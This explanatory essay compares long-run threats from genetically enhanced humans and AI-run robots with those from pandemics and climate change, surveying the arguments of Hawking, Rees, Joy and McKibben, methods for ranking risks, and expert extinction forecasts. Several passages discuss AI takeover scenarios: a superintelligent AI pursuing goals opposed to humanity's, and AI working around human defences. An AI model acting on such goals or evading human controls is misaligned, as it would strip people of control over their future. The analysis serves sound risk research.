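# Are genetically enhanced people and AI-run robots a greater long-run threat to humanity than pandemics and climate change?

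## Who has called engineered successors the greater danger, and what did they claim?

The physicist Stephen Hawking, the astronomer Martin Rees, the environmental writer Bill McKibben and the computer scientist Bill Joy have all warned that human technology may one day produce beings that replace humanity. Some versions of the warning describe people with redesigned genes, and others describe machines run by artificial intelligence (AI). A bolder claim is that these beings, which do not exist yet, are a greater long-run danger than pandemics and climate change, which already kill people. That claim is much harder to find in what these four have said or written.

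Genetic enhancement here means choosing or changing genes to raise a trait such as intelligence, strength or lifespan. Preventing a disease does not count, even if the laboratory technique is the same. Enhanced people are those whose genes someone chose or changed for this purpose. They range from a child whose parents picked an embryo for a slightly better chance of being tall to the "superhumans" described in newspapers. An AI-run robot is a machine with a body that acts in the physical world under the direction of an AI system.

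Successors are enhanced people or AI-run machines that replace humanity as the dominant beings on Earth. Displacement means that humanity loses control over its future to such successors, whether or not people die out.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people across the world, even if humanity recovers. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt what they had lost. Displacement by engineered successors could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died violently.

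### A redesigned humanity

The best-known statement about enhanced people is Hawking's. Hawking (1996) made the argument in a lecture, *Life in the Universe*, and repeated it in nearly the same words in his last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*. Newspapers presented it as news when the Sunday Times printed extracts from the book in October 2018, seven months after his death.

Hawking began by comparing how fast human DNA changes with how fast knowledge grows. By his rough count, the useful information in human DNA has changed by a few million bits over the several million years since humans evolved from apes, or about one bit a year. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) English-language publishers bring out about 50,000 new books a year, containing about a hundred billion bits. Hawking admitted that most of this is worthless, but knowledge still grows millions of times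 faster than DNA changes. People therefore have modern powers but very old brains and instincts. Aggression once helped them survive, but Hawking thought it could now destroy the entire species. He called nuclear war the most immediate danger, and also named the release of a genetically engineered virus and an unstable greenhouse effect.

Natural evolution is too slow to fix this, so he expected people to rewrite their own DNA, a process he called self-designed evolution. Doctors would begin with single-gene diseases such as cystic fibrosis. Intelligence probably depends on many genes and would be much harder to change, but he was sure people would learn to modify it during the next century, along with instincts like aggression. Governments would ban enhancement, but some people would go ahead anyway. Everyone else would be unable to compete: "Presumably, they will die out, or become unimportant."

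Hawking treated enhancement largely as a remedy. He wanted a better-natured humanity to escape disasters such as an engineered plague and a runaway climate, and he hoped that a race which had redesigned itself to remove the risk of self-destruction would go on to settle other planets and stars. He mentioned the fate of the "unimproved humans" only in passing. Beyond the remark about competition and some "major political problems", he did not explain how they would lose out, and his "presumably" shows that he was largely assuming it. In the lecture he predicted displacement, with fair confidence about the technology but much less detail about the social consequences, and he did not judge whether it would be worse than a plague or a ruined climate.

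Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, wrote in a Gulf Times column that genetic modification and cyborg technologies, which join machine parts to living bodies, could make human beings mentally and physically malleable. This new kind of evolution would take only centuries. Readers today still feel some kinship with the artists of antiquity because human nature has barely changed since, but Rees saw no reason to assume that the dominant intelligences of a few centuries from now would feel any kinship with us. He called the prospect "perhaps the greatest dilemma".

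In a later talk, *Curtains For Us All?*, Rees (2017) was more definite that a posthuman future was coming and less inclined to think that biology would lead. He said that the world was "almost certainly" moving towards a future in which something genetically engineered from us, or more likely an electronic device with robotic abilities, surpasses human intelligence. He expected governments on Earth to restrain genetic modification for ethical and prudential reasons. Pioneers on Mars would be beyond those regulators' reach and would have a strong reason to adapt their bodies to a hostile planet, so he thought the posthuman era would probably start there. If he is right, the danger from enhanced people depends partly on whether anyone manages to live on Mars, which makes it rather remote for people on Earth.

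### Machines, and things that copy themselves

In the 1996 lecture, Hawking also said that machines could eventually replace DNA-based life. Journeys between stars take too long for creatures with our lifespan, he argued, and durable machines that could mine material and build more machines would be better suited to them. By the time of his last book, he was also worried about AI on Earth. Extracts in the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* include his warning that a super-intelligent AI would be very good at achieving its goals, and that people would be in trouble if those goals differed from theirs. He compared humanity to ants on land that an engineer plans to flood for a hydroelectric scheme, without any ill will towards the ants.

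Joy (2000), the co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had begun to fear that his own work would help to produce "the technology that may replace our species". In *Why the future doesn't need us*, he grouped genetics with robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) because their products might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered organism or a self-building robot can multiply, and a single mistake can multiply with it. Joy added that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas knowledge alone might be enough to misuse the newer technologies, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. He thought that computing power would make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, and that from there it was a small step to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself.

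Enhanced people play a minor part in Joy's argument. He warned that if humanity re-engineered itself into "several separate and unequal species" it would threaten the idea of equality on which democracy rests. This is a serious political objection, but he did not describe those species fighting or replacing one another. His main concern about genetics was what he called a White Plague, after a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist releases a contagious disease of his own design. This complicates citing Joy for the view that genetic engineering is a greater danger than pandemics, because the genetic danger he feared most was an engineered pandemic.

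McKibben, who founded the climate campaign 350.org, warned about AI and human germline engineering as well as climate change in his book *Falter* (2019). Germline engineering changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. In a Scientific American interview about the book, *Environmental Thinker Bill McKibben Sounds Warning on Technology*, he said he grouped the three because climate change undermines nature and the two technologies undermine human nature. He left open whether the disaster stories about AI are true, but he thought even an AI that worked exactly as its makers intended would supplant human beings "as the measure of meaning in the world". He found the health risks and the prospect of "etching inequality into our genes" persuasive reasons against engineering children, but his deepest reason had to do with what it means to be human.

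McKibben called these threats existential in a different sense from Hawking or Joy. A population that has lost its sense of purpose is still alive and may still govern itself. Whether it has suffered a permanent and drastic loss of prospects depends on how much of the value of human life comes from being the ones who think, choose and make things.

### What the authors feared most

In these statements, no author ranks enhanced people and AI-run robots together above pandemics and climate change. Those who said what worried them most usually named something else.

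Rees is the clearest case. In the 2017 talk he described a lone ecological fanatic who believes the planet has too many people and releases a pathogen to reduce the number. Governments and most terrorists avoid such weapons because nobody can control whom they kill, but this person would not care. The equipment is small, has legitimate uses and is found in many university and industrial laboratories, and Rees doubted that worldwide rules on it could be enforced. He called this scenario "number one on my list of not entirely unrealistic scares". In the newspaper column he wrote that an accidental release ("bio error") and a deliberate one ("bio terror") were both possible within 10 to 15 years, but he did not forecast either.

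Rees therefore feared the pathogen more than his "greatest dilemma", the remaking of human beings. The pathogen could come within years, while remaking human beings would take centuries, so a reader who cares mainly about the distant future might reverse his order. Rees did not, and he treated the far future as nearly unknowable, writing that it was "anyone's guess" whether electronic entities would have taken over by then.

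McKibben was alarmed by both technologies, but he ended his interview by calling climate change "this greatest of crises". The Register (2000) fairly summarized Joy's view that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction. Joy did not compare them with climate change.

Reports disagree about what Hawking considered the greatest threat. According to the World Economic Forum, his book ranks an asteroid collision as the top threat to Earth and climate change as the more immediate one, and ShortList gave the same order. Business Insider interpreted the book as naming nuclear war as the likely biggest threat to humanity. ScienceAlert concluded that, in his view, superhumans were "probably not the greatest threat" and that a super-intelligent AI or some planetary disaster probably was. *Hawking warns that humanity faces disaster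 from man-made threats*, in the Cambridge student newspaper Varsity, reported that he had earlier listed nuclear war, catastrophic global warming and genetically engineered viruses when asked how the world would end.

Hawking's lists of the greatest dangers differ largely because the dangers differ in timing. A large asteroid will strike eventually, and he thought people had no defence against it, while nuclear war could begin this week. He seems never to have tried to rank all the dangers together. But enhanced people top none of his lists, and AI ranks considerably higher than they do, so his views give some support to the claim about AI-run robots but very little to the claim about genetic enhancement.

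### What the headlines added

Coverage in October 2018 contributed much to the impression that Hawking feared enhanced people above all. An article on the blog Fresh Science Trends, titled *Stephen Hawking's last fear was rise of the superhuman* (2018), opened by reporting that a new species "could destroy the rest of humanity". Hawking had written that other people would die out or become unimportant, and he did not describe an attack, as the word "destroy" suggests.

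Reporters also reversed Hawking's point about aggression. Fortune (2018) wrote that wealthy people could alter genes to create people who are "extremely intelligent or even aggressive", and the Space.com article *Stephen Hawking Said 'Superhumans' Will Replace Us. Was He Right?* described people modifying humans to be "more aggressive and dangerous". Hawking said only that people will learn to modify such instincts. His 1996 lecture makes clear that he meant reducing aggression, which he described there as an inherited fault that threatens everyone, and that he wanted humanity to become "better natured". The World Economic Forum came closer to his tone when it remarked that he seemed "curiously enthusiastic" about the idea. But when it quoted his hope of settling other planets, it omitted his reason, which was to reduce the risk of self-destruction.

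One comparison set both kinds of successor against present dangers, though it began as entertainment. At Silicon Valley's first Comic Con, the physician-scientist Danielle Teller and her husband Astro, who runs Alphabet's research division X, debated whether "superbabies" or AI would destroy civilisation. In *What will destroy us first*, her later account of the debate, Teller ranked both below environmental destruction and human strife, which she said had together "wiped out infinitely more civilizations". This is a poor argument about the long run. Superbabies and robot armies do not exist, so the fact that they have destroyed no civilisations is not evidence about what they would do. Her evidence on AI is also out of date, since she wrote that computers could not manage a three-minute conversation with a barista, which they can now do easily.

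### Harm and replacement

Pandemics kill people, and climate change destroys homes and harvests, but the survivors of both are still human, with the same claim on the future. Counting deaths and losses captures much of what is bad about each and allows a rough comparison between them.

Counting deaths is a poor way to measure the threat that successors would replace people. Hawking's phrase covers two outcomes, that unimproved humans die out or that they become unimportant, and the number of deaths could differ greatly between them. If unimproved humans became unimportant, nobody need die early. They could even die out without anyone's life being cut short, if most parents over several generations chose enhancement for their children. The successors would then be the great-grandchildren of the people they replaced. AI-run robots would not be descended from people, so people who lost the Earth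 to them would leave no family in charge of it.

People also disagree about whether replacement would be bad at all, while hardly anyone doubts that a plague would be. In an article carried by Fresh Science Trends, Chris Rapley, a climate scientist at University College London, said that enhanced people might be able to act together on evidence where present humans cannot, and that the demise of unaltered people would then be "necessary" to spare the planet further damage. By McKibben's reasoning, the same change would be a loss even if it stopped global warming and harmed nobody's health.

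## By what measures can such different dangers be ranked?

People who agree on every fact about pandemics, climate change, enhanced people and robots can still rank them differently if they use different measures. Ranking them by likely deaths in the next ten years will put pandemics near the top, but ranking them by the chance that humanity loses its future for good may put AI-run machines there, although nothing of the kind has happened yet.

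### Probability and deaths

Ranking dangers by probability alone favours frequent ones, such as new strains of influenza, so a mild epidemic outranks the end of the world if the epidemic is likelier. Counting deaths corrects this, but it favours dangers that kill quickly and visibly over slower ones such as climate change, and it can miss displacement altogether.

Expected loss combines the two measures:

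expected loss = probability × loss

A 10% chance of 1,000 deaths gives an expected loss of 100 deaths, which would be the average if the same gamble were repeated many times. Expected loss puts a likely small disaster and an unlikely large one on the same scale.

Some researchers prefer not to reduce a danger to one number. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives each danger from AI a profile of several attributes and maps the chains of events through which it could cause harm. It counts a risk as catastrophic if it threatens widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. Profiles help people choose precautions, since different attributes call for different ones. But ranking two dangers by their profiles requires deciding how much each attribute matters, which again reduces each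 danger to a single number.

### Bostrom's grid

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly they affect each one. In his first grid, he classed each danger as personal, local or global, and as either endurable or terminal. "Terminal" covered death as well as lasting injuries that ruin a person's or a people's prospects, such as permanent enslavement. He classed moderate global warming as global and endurable because he thought humanity could recover from it or cope with it.

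Bostrom enlarged the grid in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Scope now runs from one person to almost all future generations, and severity runs from imperceptible to crushing. These are his own examples:

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
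| Global | Warming by 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
| Trans-generational (many generations) | Loss of one beetle species | Dark age | Ageing |
| Pan-generational (almost all future generations) | Loss of one Picasso painting | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential risk |

Probability is a third dimension, which this table does not show. If two dangers are equally likely, the one nearer the bottom right corner is worse.

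The grid handles displacement better than a death toll does, because a permanent and drastic loss of prospects counts as crushing even if nobody dies. Where enhanced people belong on it depends on a question about values that no grid can settle. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean "Earth-originating intelligent life", so a species that redesigned itself would reach the bottom corner only if the change were also a great loss.

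*A New Typology of Risks*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, objects that the scope axis mixes space and time. The personal, local and global steps describe how far a harm spreads, while the later steps describe how long it lasts. The death of a small people's language, for example, is both local and permanent, so it has no natural place on the scale. This flaw matters less for the dangers compared here, since all of them could reach most of the world, but it makes it easy to forget that a global disaster can be quite brief.

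Reversibility is the part of severity on which the four dangers differ most. The philosopher Toby Ord gave two examples of irreversible disaster without extinction in an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books blog. In one, a catastrophe damages civilisation and the environment so badly that people remain foragers for ever. In the other, a totalitarian regime that can never be removed takes over the whole world. Ranking by reversibility puts dangers higher if they leave nobody able to repair the damage. A plague eventually ends and its survivors can rebuild, whereas people who had lost control to a more capable successor would need its permission to rebuild. The weakness of this measure is that it relies on forecasts that damage will last for ever, which are probably harder to check than a death toll.

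Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by Derek Parfit to show how much worse an irreversible disaster could be. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because killing the last 1% would also end humanity's future. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion.

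### Dangers that recur and dangers met once

A large asteroid could strike in any year, and surviving this year doesn't make next year any safer. A new technology may be most dangerous when it first arrives. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, calls the first kind of danger a state risk and the second a step or transition risk, and credits the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The longer humanity is exposed to a state risk, the more likely it is to suffer the disaster, but a step risk does not generally grow with time in this way.

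If a recurring danger has the same probability p each year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance that it strikes at least once in n years is:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term in brackets is the chance of getting through one year safely. Raising it to the power n gives the chance of getting through n years safely, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of disaster in that period. A 0.1% chance of disaster each year becomes about 0.2% over two years, 1% over ten and 9.5% over a century.

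The period considered can therefore reverse a ranking. Suppose, as an invented case, that a new technology carries a one-time 5% chance of disaster when it arrives. If it arrives next year, the danger it poses over the following decade is about five times as great as this recurring danger. The recurring danger overtakes it after about 51 years and is about twice as great over a century. If the technology takes 30 years to arrive, it does not appear in a ten-year ranking. A longer period includes dangers from technologies that do not exist yet and gives small annual risks more time to accumulate.

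McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, used the distinction to ask whether a later arrival of superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than the best human minds) would make humanity safer. Delay reduces the step risk by giving researchers longer to make such a system safe, but each year of delay adds a year of exposure to other dangers. McAleese guessed that an extra year of research would lower the risk from AI by about one percentage point. If so, delay is worthwhile as long as the other dangers together add less than one percentage point of risk per year. He called his guess very uncertain, and the answer depends heavily on it.

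Real dangers fit these two types only roughly. Natural pandemics recur roughly as the formula assumes. Climate change doesn't fit the formula, because each year's warming builds on the years before it, so the years aren't independent. Engineered pandemics begin as a step, when the necessary methods become available, and continue as a state, because somebody could misuse those methods in any later year. Nuclear weapons followed the same course. Writers usually treat advanced AI as a step, though developers release one system after another, and each release might carry its own risk. Genetic enhancement would spread over generations, so it is hard to name the year when humanity would take the step.

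### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Danger A has a 20% chance of killing 1% of the world's 8 billion people, which is 80 million deaths. Its expected loss is 0.2 × 80 million, or 16 million deaths. Danger B has only a 0.1% chance of happening but would kill everyone, so its expected loss is 0.001 × 8 billion, or 8 million deaths.

Danger A is 200 times as likely as Danger B and has twice as many expected deaths, so it ranks first by both measures. Danger B ranks first by the number of people who would die if it happened, by the chance of extinction and by irreversibility.

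Danger A's lead in expected deaths would disappear if danger B's probability were 0.2% instead of 0.1%. At 1%, B's expected loss would be 80 million deaths, five times that of A. Hardly anyone could confidently tell 0.1% from 1% for a danger that has never occurred.

The order also changes if future people count. Suppose that 100 billion people would live in the future if humanity survived, and that A, whose survivors recover, prevents none of those lives. B then threatens 108 billion lives, and its expected loss is 108 million even at the original probability of 0.1%. Only 8 billion future lives would be enough to make the two expected losses equal. The ranking therefore depends on whether preventing a life from beginning is a loss comparable to a death. People who think it isn't will still put A first.

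Discounting is a compromise between counting future lives fully and not counting them at all. At a discount rate of d a year, a life that begins n years from now counts as 1/(1 + d)ⁿ of a life today. The last three rows of the table spread the 100 billion future lives evenly over 1,000 years, at 100 million births a year.

| What counts | Expected loss from A (millions) | Expected loss from B (millions) |
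|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 16 | 8 |
| People alive now, with B's probability raised to 1% | 16 | 80 |
| Present and future people, no discounting | 16 | 108 |
| Future people discounted at 0.1% a year | 16 | 71 |
| Future people discounted at 1% a year | 16 | 18 |
| Future people discounted at 2% a year | 16 | 13 |

At any discount rate above about 1.25%, A ranks first again. A difference of one percentage point in the rate can therefore decide whether an unlikely extinction ranks above a likely disaster.

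### Should later harms count for less?

Parfit thought that the passage of time was no reason to care less about a harm. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, he wrote that nobody discounts a harm by a percentage for each yard of distance, and he thought a discount for time was just as unjustified. He also wrote that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year would outweigh a billion deaths in 400 years. The correct figure is about 285 million, which is still troubling.

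Parfit accepted several reasons for giving less weight to distant effects. For example, a prediction about the far future may be wrong, or somebody may have found a remedy by then. Future people may also be richer, so losing a given sum of money would hurt them less. But Parfit wanted each reason judged separately, because none of them grows at a steady rate each year. Some predictions even become more likely with time. A recurring danger is more likely to have struck at least once by 2126 than by 2036.

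One argument for a small discount survives his criticism because it concerns probability. Future people will exist only if humanity lasts long enough. *A formula for success* (2020), a review of the discount rate by the economic consultancy Oxera, counts the chance that society will "fail to survive" a given year among the risks to public projects. If that risk were 0.1% each year, the chance that anyone is alive in 1,000 years would be about 37%, and weighting future lives by that chance would give the same figures as discounting them at about 0.1% a year. Using such a rate here is somewhat circular, though, because the annual chance of catastrophe includes the dangers that the ranking is supposed to compare. A person who fears them more will discount the future more and care less about losing it.

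Economists have argued over the discount rate chiefly because of climate change, according to Greaves's survey of the debate, *Discounting for climate change*. People pay to cut emissions now and receive much of the benefit long afterwards, so a high rate makes climate policy look like a poor investment. The same is true of any precaution against successors who might arrive centuries from now. A high rate weakens the case for pandemic precautions least, because a new pandemic could begin this year.

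### When a tiny probability outweighs everything

Expected loss gives strange results when the possible loss is vast. Bostrom calculated that if Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, at least 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) lives depend on human survival. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. He concluded that one might argue for choosing even the smallest reduction in existential risk over saving a billion people with certainty.

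Many readers will distrust the method for this reason. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a danger with one chance in 500 million of ending humanity has an expected loss of 20 million lives and outranks Danger A, which has one chance in five of killing 80 million people. Yet no one can distinguish one chance in 500 million from one in 500 billion. Whoever imagines the largest catastrophe would win every comparison, and present suffering would never come first. Bostrom offered his rule of giving priority to avoiding existential catastrophe as a rule of thumb, and he accepted that there are other moral ends. But he did not say how small a probability must be before one may ignore it.

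David Thorstad replied in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) by asking how much future a world as dangerous as the pessimists describe could expect to have. His argument does not require ignoring small probabilities or discounting future people. In the simplest version of his model, which he took from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, every century is equally valuable, the risk of extinction r is the same in each century, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected future is then worth (1 − r)/r centuries, which is four centuries at a risk of 20% a century and nearly a thousand at 0.1%.

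Even a thousand centuries is only 100,000 years, far short of Bostrom's billion. For the expected future to last a billion years, the risk would have to be about one in ten million per century. So anyone who believes that extinction is likely, and that the risk will stay constant, cannot consistently count on 10¹⁶ lives. In this model, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, so a higher estimate of the risk does not make the same proportional reduction more valuable.

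Pessimists can escape this by supposing that the present danger is temporary. If humanity gets through a few perilous centuries and the risk then drops to almost nothing, surviving this century could still be enormously valuable. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and thinks it is probably false. McAleese described one way it might come true, in which a superintelligent AI that shared human goals prevents all further catastrophes. The value of avoiding every other danger would then depend partly on an optimistic forecast about AI. Whether or not that forecast is correct, Thorstad seems right that the astronomical totals do not follow from the size of the threat and need a separate defence.

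### Evidence without a track record

Nobody can estimate the risk of human extinction the way insurers estimate the risk of car accidents, from millions of past cases. Ord explained to Fitch that estimating the probability of a 1% event might take a thousand trials, about ten of them ending in disaster, and that an existential catastrophe allows no trials. He relies instead on evidential probabilities, meaning the degree of confidence that the best available evidence supports. He admitted that scientists are less used to this kind of reasoning and that it carries its own risk of overreaction.

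Bostrom defends such estimates with the example of a cave that may or may not contain a hungry lion. Entering is unsafe as long as you cannot tell, even if the cave turns out to be empty. He also argues that humanity's survival over hundreds of thousands of years offers some reassurance about natural dangers, but very little about new technologies. This is a fair reason to take an unprecedented danger seriously, but it does not establish how seriously, which a ranking requires.

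The evidence is much better for some dangers than for others. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* contrasts asteroid impacts, for which scientists have relevant data and fairly well-established models, with dangers for which even the order of magnitude of the risk may remain uncertain after much research. Historical pandemics and temperature records provide plenty of information about moderate disasters, but less about a plague or a hotter climate that would end civilisation. There are no past cases of successors displacing humanity, although tests of present technology can show whether some of the necessary abilities exist.

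Ranking by strength of evidence would put pandemics and climate change first, but poor evidence does not make a danger small, and it can even raise the estimated risk. Bostrom, drawing on work by Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, notes that when the calculated probability of disaster is tiny, the chance of a hidden mistake in the analysis may be much greater. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the calculated risk is one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the calculation is badly wrong and the true risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. A sensible ranking would give a range for each danger and treat dangers as tied where their ranges overlap widely.

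Other researchers have looked for measures that depend less on knowing the probability of disaster. *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks* mentions a proposal to classify dangers by how urgently they need to be prevented, and another to rank them by the expected benefit of preventive measures. The second would rank a moderate danger with a cheap remedy above a terrible one that nobody knows how to reduce. That is a reasonable way to spend a budget, but it does not show which danger is greater.

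### Dangers that respond to defences

One measure is whether a danger can adapt to the defences against it. An asteroid does not change course because somebody has built a rocket to deflect it. A virus can evolve past a vaccine, but it does so without a plan, whereas a terrorist can study the vaccine before attacking. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom cited as a warning the Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. He wrote that genetic medicine will bring better cures, but there is no guarantee that defence will keep pace with attack.

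A defence may reduce risk less when the danger can adapt to it. Suppose a danger has a 3% chance of causing disaster, divided equally among three routes, and a government blocks one of them. The chance falls to about 2% if the danger is a natural process, but may stay close to 3% if it is an intelligent opponent who can switch to another route. Judging dangers by adaptability therefore ranks deliberate attacks higher, along with capable AI systems and enhanced people if they ever have goals opposed to ours. Past safety is also weaker evidence of future safety when an opponent is still looking for a gap.

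However, an opponent's intelligence can work in the defender's favour, because an intelligent opponent can sometimes be deterred, unlike a hurricane. Broad and Metz observe in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process* that states hesitate to use anthrax because they fear retaliation. Deterrence works only on opponents who have something to lose and believe the threat. That includes most governments, but not the lone fanatic whom Rees feared. Deterrence might work on some enhanced people, who would still have bodies and families. Whether it would work on an AI system depends on what the system was trying to achieve.

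Defences also weaken for reasons unrelated to any attacker. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) argue that when a complex system such as a civilisation collapses, its vulnerabilities and its exposure to hazards may matter more than the hazard itself. The same outbreak does far more damage where hospitals are already failing. Rankings that score each danger separately tend to miss this. Ord told Fitch that a century of quarrels over a changing climate would leave nations less able to deal with other threats, and he thought climate change added more existential risk in this way than it posed directly. By the same reasoning, the importance of climate change is how much total risk would fall without it, which could be much more than its direct risk.

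### Why new dangers are more frightening

People rank dangers by feeling before they calculate the risks. "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones," James K. Hammitt, the director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz in September 2026. For example, he said, people wrongly regard airlines as more dangerous than cars because they drive more often than they fly. He said AI causes great social concern because it "is obviously not understood and not under our perceived control".

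Psychologists had found much the same pattern decades earlier. From the late 1970s, Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, and found that fear depended heavily on how unfamiliar a hazard was and how much dread it inspired. Lack of control and the potential for catastrophe both added to the dread. Genetically enhanced people and AI-run robots have nearly all of these qualities, while seasonal influenza, which kills people every winter, has almost none.

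Hammitt's remarks explain why people worry about AI, but they do not measure the risk or show that the fear is exaggerated. Accident statistics can show whether a fear of flying is excessive. No such statistics exist for successors, so the fear of them could be too great or too small. Familiarity can also make people underestimate a danger, as when they stop noticing a disease that returns every year.

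People also seem to underreact to the very largest disasters. Bostrom suggested that experience with wild animals, accidents and epidemics shaped our instincts about risk but did not prepare us for a disaster from which nobody recovers. People are also bad at feeling differences in scale. Researchers have found that people are about as willing to help save 2,000 birds as 200,000, so they are unlikely to feel the difference between 80 million deaths and 8 billion.

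Specialists have biases of their own. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company and knew the effective altruism movement at Oxford in its early years, told Broad and Metz that too many thinkers on AI risk interpret every event through a story they have told for more than a decade. Some of them may have seen the problem sooner than others did, and their early conviction is not evidence that they are wrong. But it makes their estimates less independent of one another than a reader might assume from a list of names.

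## What do published rankings and forecasts say?

AI ranks above pandemics and climate change in most estimates of what could end humanity this century, but below both in the one major ranking that looks only two years ahead. None of the rankings discussed here has a separate entry for genetic enhancement or scores AI-run robots separately from other uses of AI.

### Estimates of extinction

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, circulated an informal survey at a conference on global catastrophic risks. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the participants' best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The participants estimated separately how likely each danger was to kill at least a million people, at least a billion people, and everyone. These were some of the median answers:

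| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

AI ranks last of these six risks by the chance of a million deaths, but joint first by the chance of extinction. The median estimate was the same for AI killing a billion people as for AI killing everyone, so participants seem to have assumed that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill the rest. They expected almost any natural pandemic to leave survivors.

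The median estimate of extinction from all causes was 19%. According to an old version of Wikipedia's article *Global catastrophic risk*, the conference report advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt" and warned of the participants' cognitive biases. The survey did not cover climate change. People who attend a conference on catastrophe are more likely than most to expect one. Nanotechnology weapons, which tied with AI for first place, are not listed separately in any of the later rankings, which suggests that such lists partly reflect what people feared at the time.

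In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gives his personal estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe, which includes more than extinction, in the next hundred years. He ranked AI with goals opposed to ours highest, at 1 in 10. He put engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, climate change and nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 each, and natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000. His total for all dangers was 1 in 6.

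Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. The risk from AI could therefore be anywhere from about 3% to 30% and the risk from engineered pandemics from about 1% to 10%, so engineered pandemics could be the greater risk. Climate change would still rank below both, at 0.3% at most, though that figure covers only its direct risk.

### Forecasters against specialists

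In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 80 specialists and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events a few months or years ahead. Anderson (2026) reported in *Is The World Ending?* that the superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4%, and the AI specialists at 3%.

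The specialists were also more pessimistic about other dangers. Their median forecast for extinction from any cause was 6%, compared with 1% among the superforecasters. The two groups' medians were 1% and 0.01% for extinction from an engineered pathogen, and about 0.5% and 0.07% for extinction from nuclear war. Both groups ranked AI first as an extinction risk, but they disagreed about the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Specialists still ranked AI first, at 12% compared with 8% for nuclear war, while superforecasters ranked nuclear war first, at 4% compared with about 2% for AI.

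The organisers had hoped that debate would bring the groups' forecasts closer together. Participants debated in teams for months, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, but the gap on AI barely narrowed. Neither group is clearly more reliable. The superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions with clear answers, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction. The specialists knew more about the technology, but many had entered the field because they already feared it. They were also much more likely than the superforecasters to have ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading danger.

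The Institute has since found some evidence against the lower AI figure. When it checked the tournament's short-term questions in 2025, it found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. They had given an AI system a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This makes the superforecasters' 0.4% less trustworthy, but it doesn't show that the specialists' 3% is correct, because a person can underestimate AI progress and still be right that AI won't kill everyone. The Institute found no clear link between accuracy on the short-term questions and worry about extinction.

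In a separate project published in 2024, the Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend eight weeks examining their disagreement. The worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The groups were much closer on the next thousand years, over which the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction or other severe harm to humanity. So they disagree partly about how soon the harm would come. For a reader concerned with the distant future, the sceptics' 30% matters more than their 0.12%, though a forecast over a thousand years mostly reflects the forecaster's attitude.

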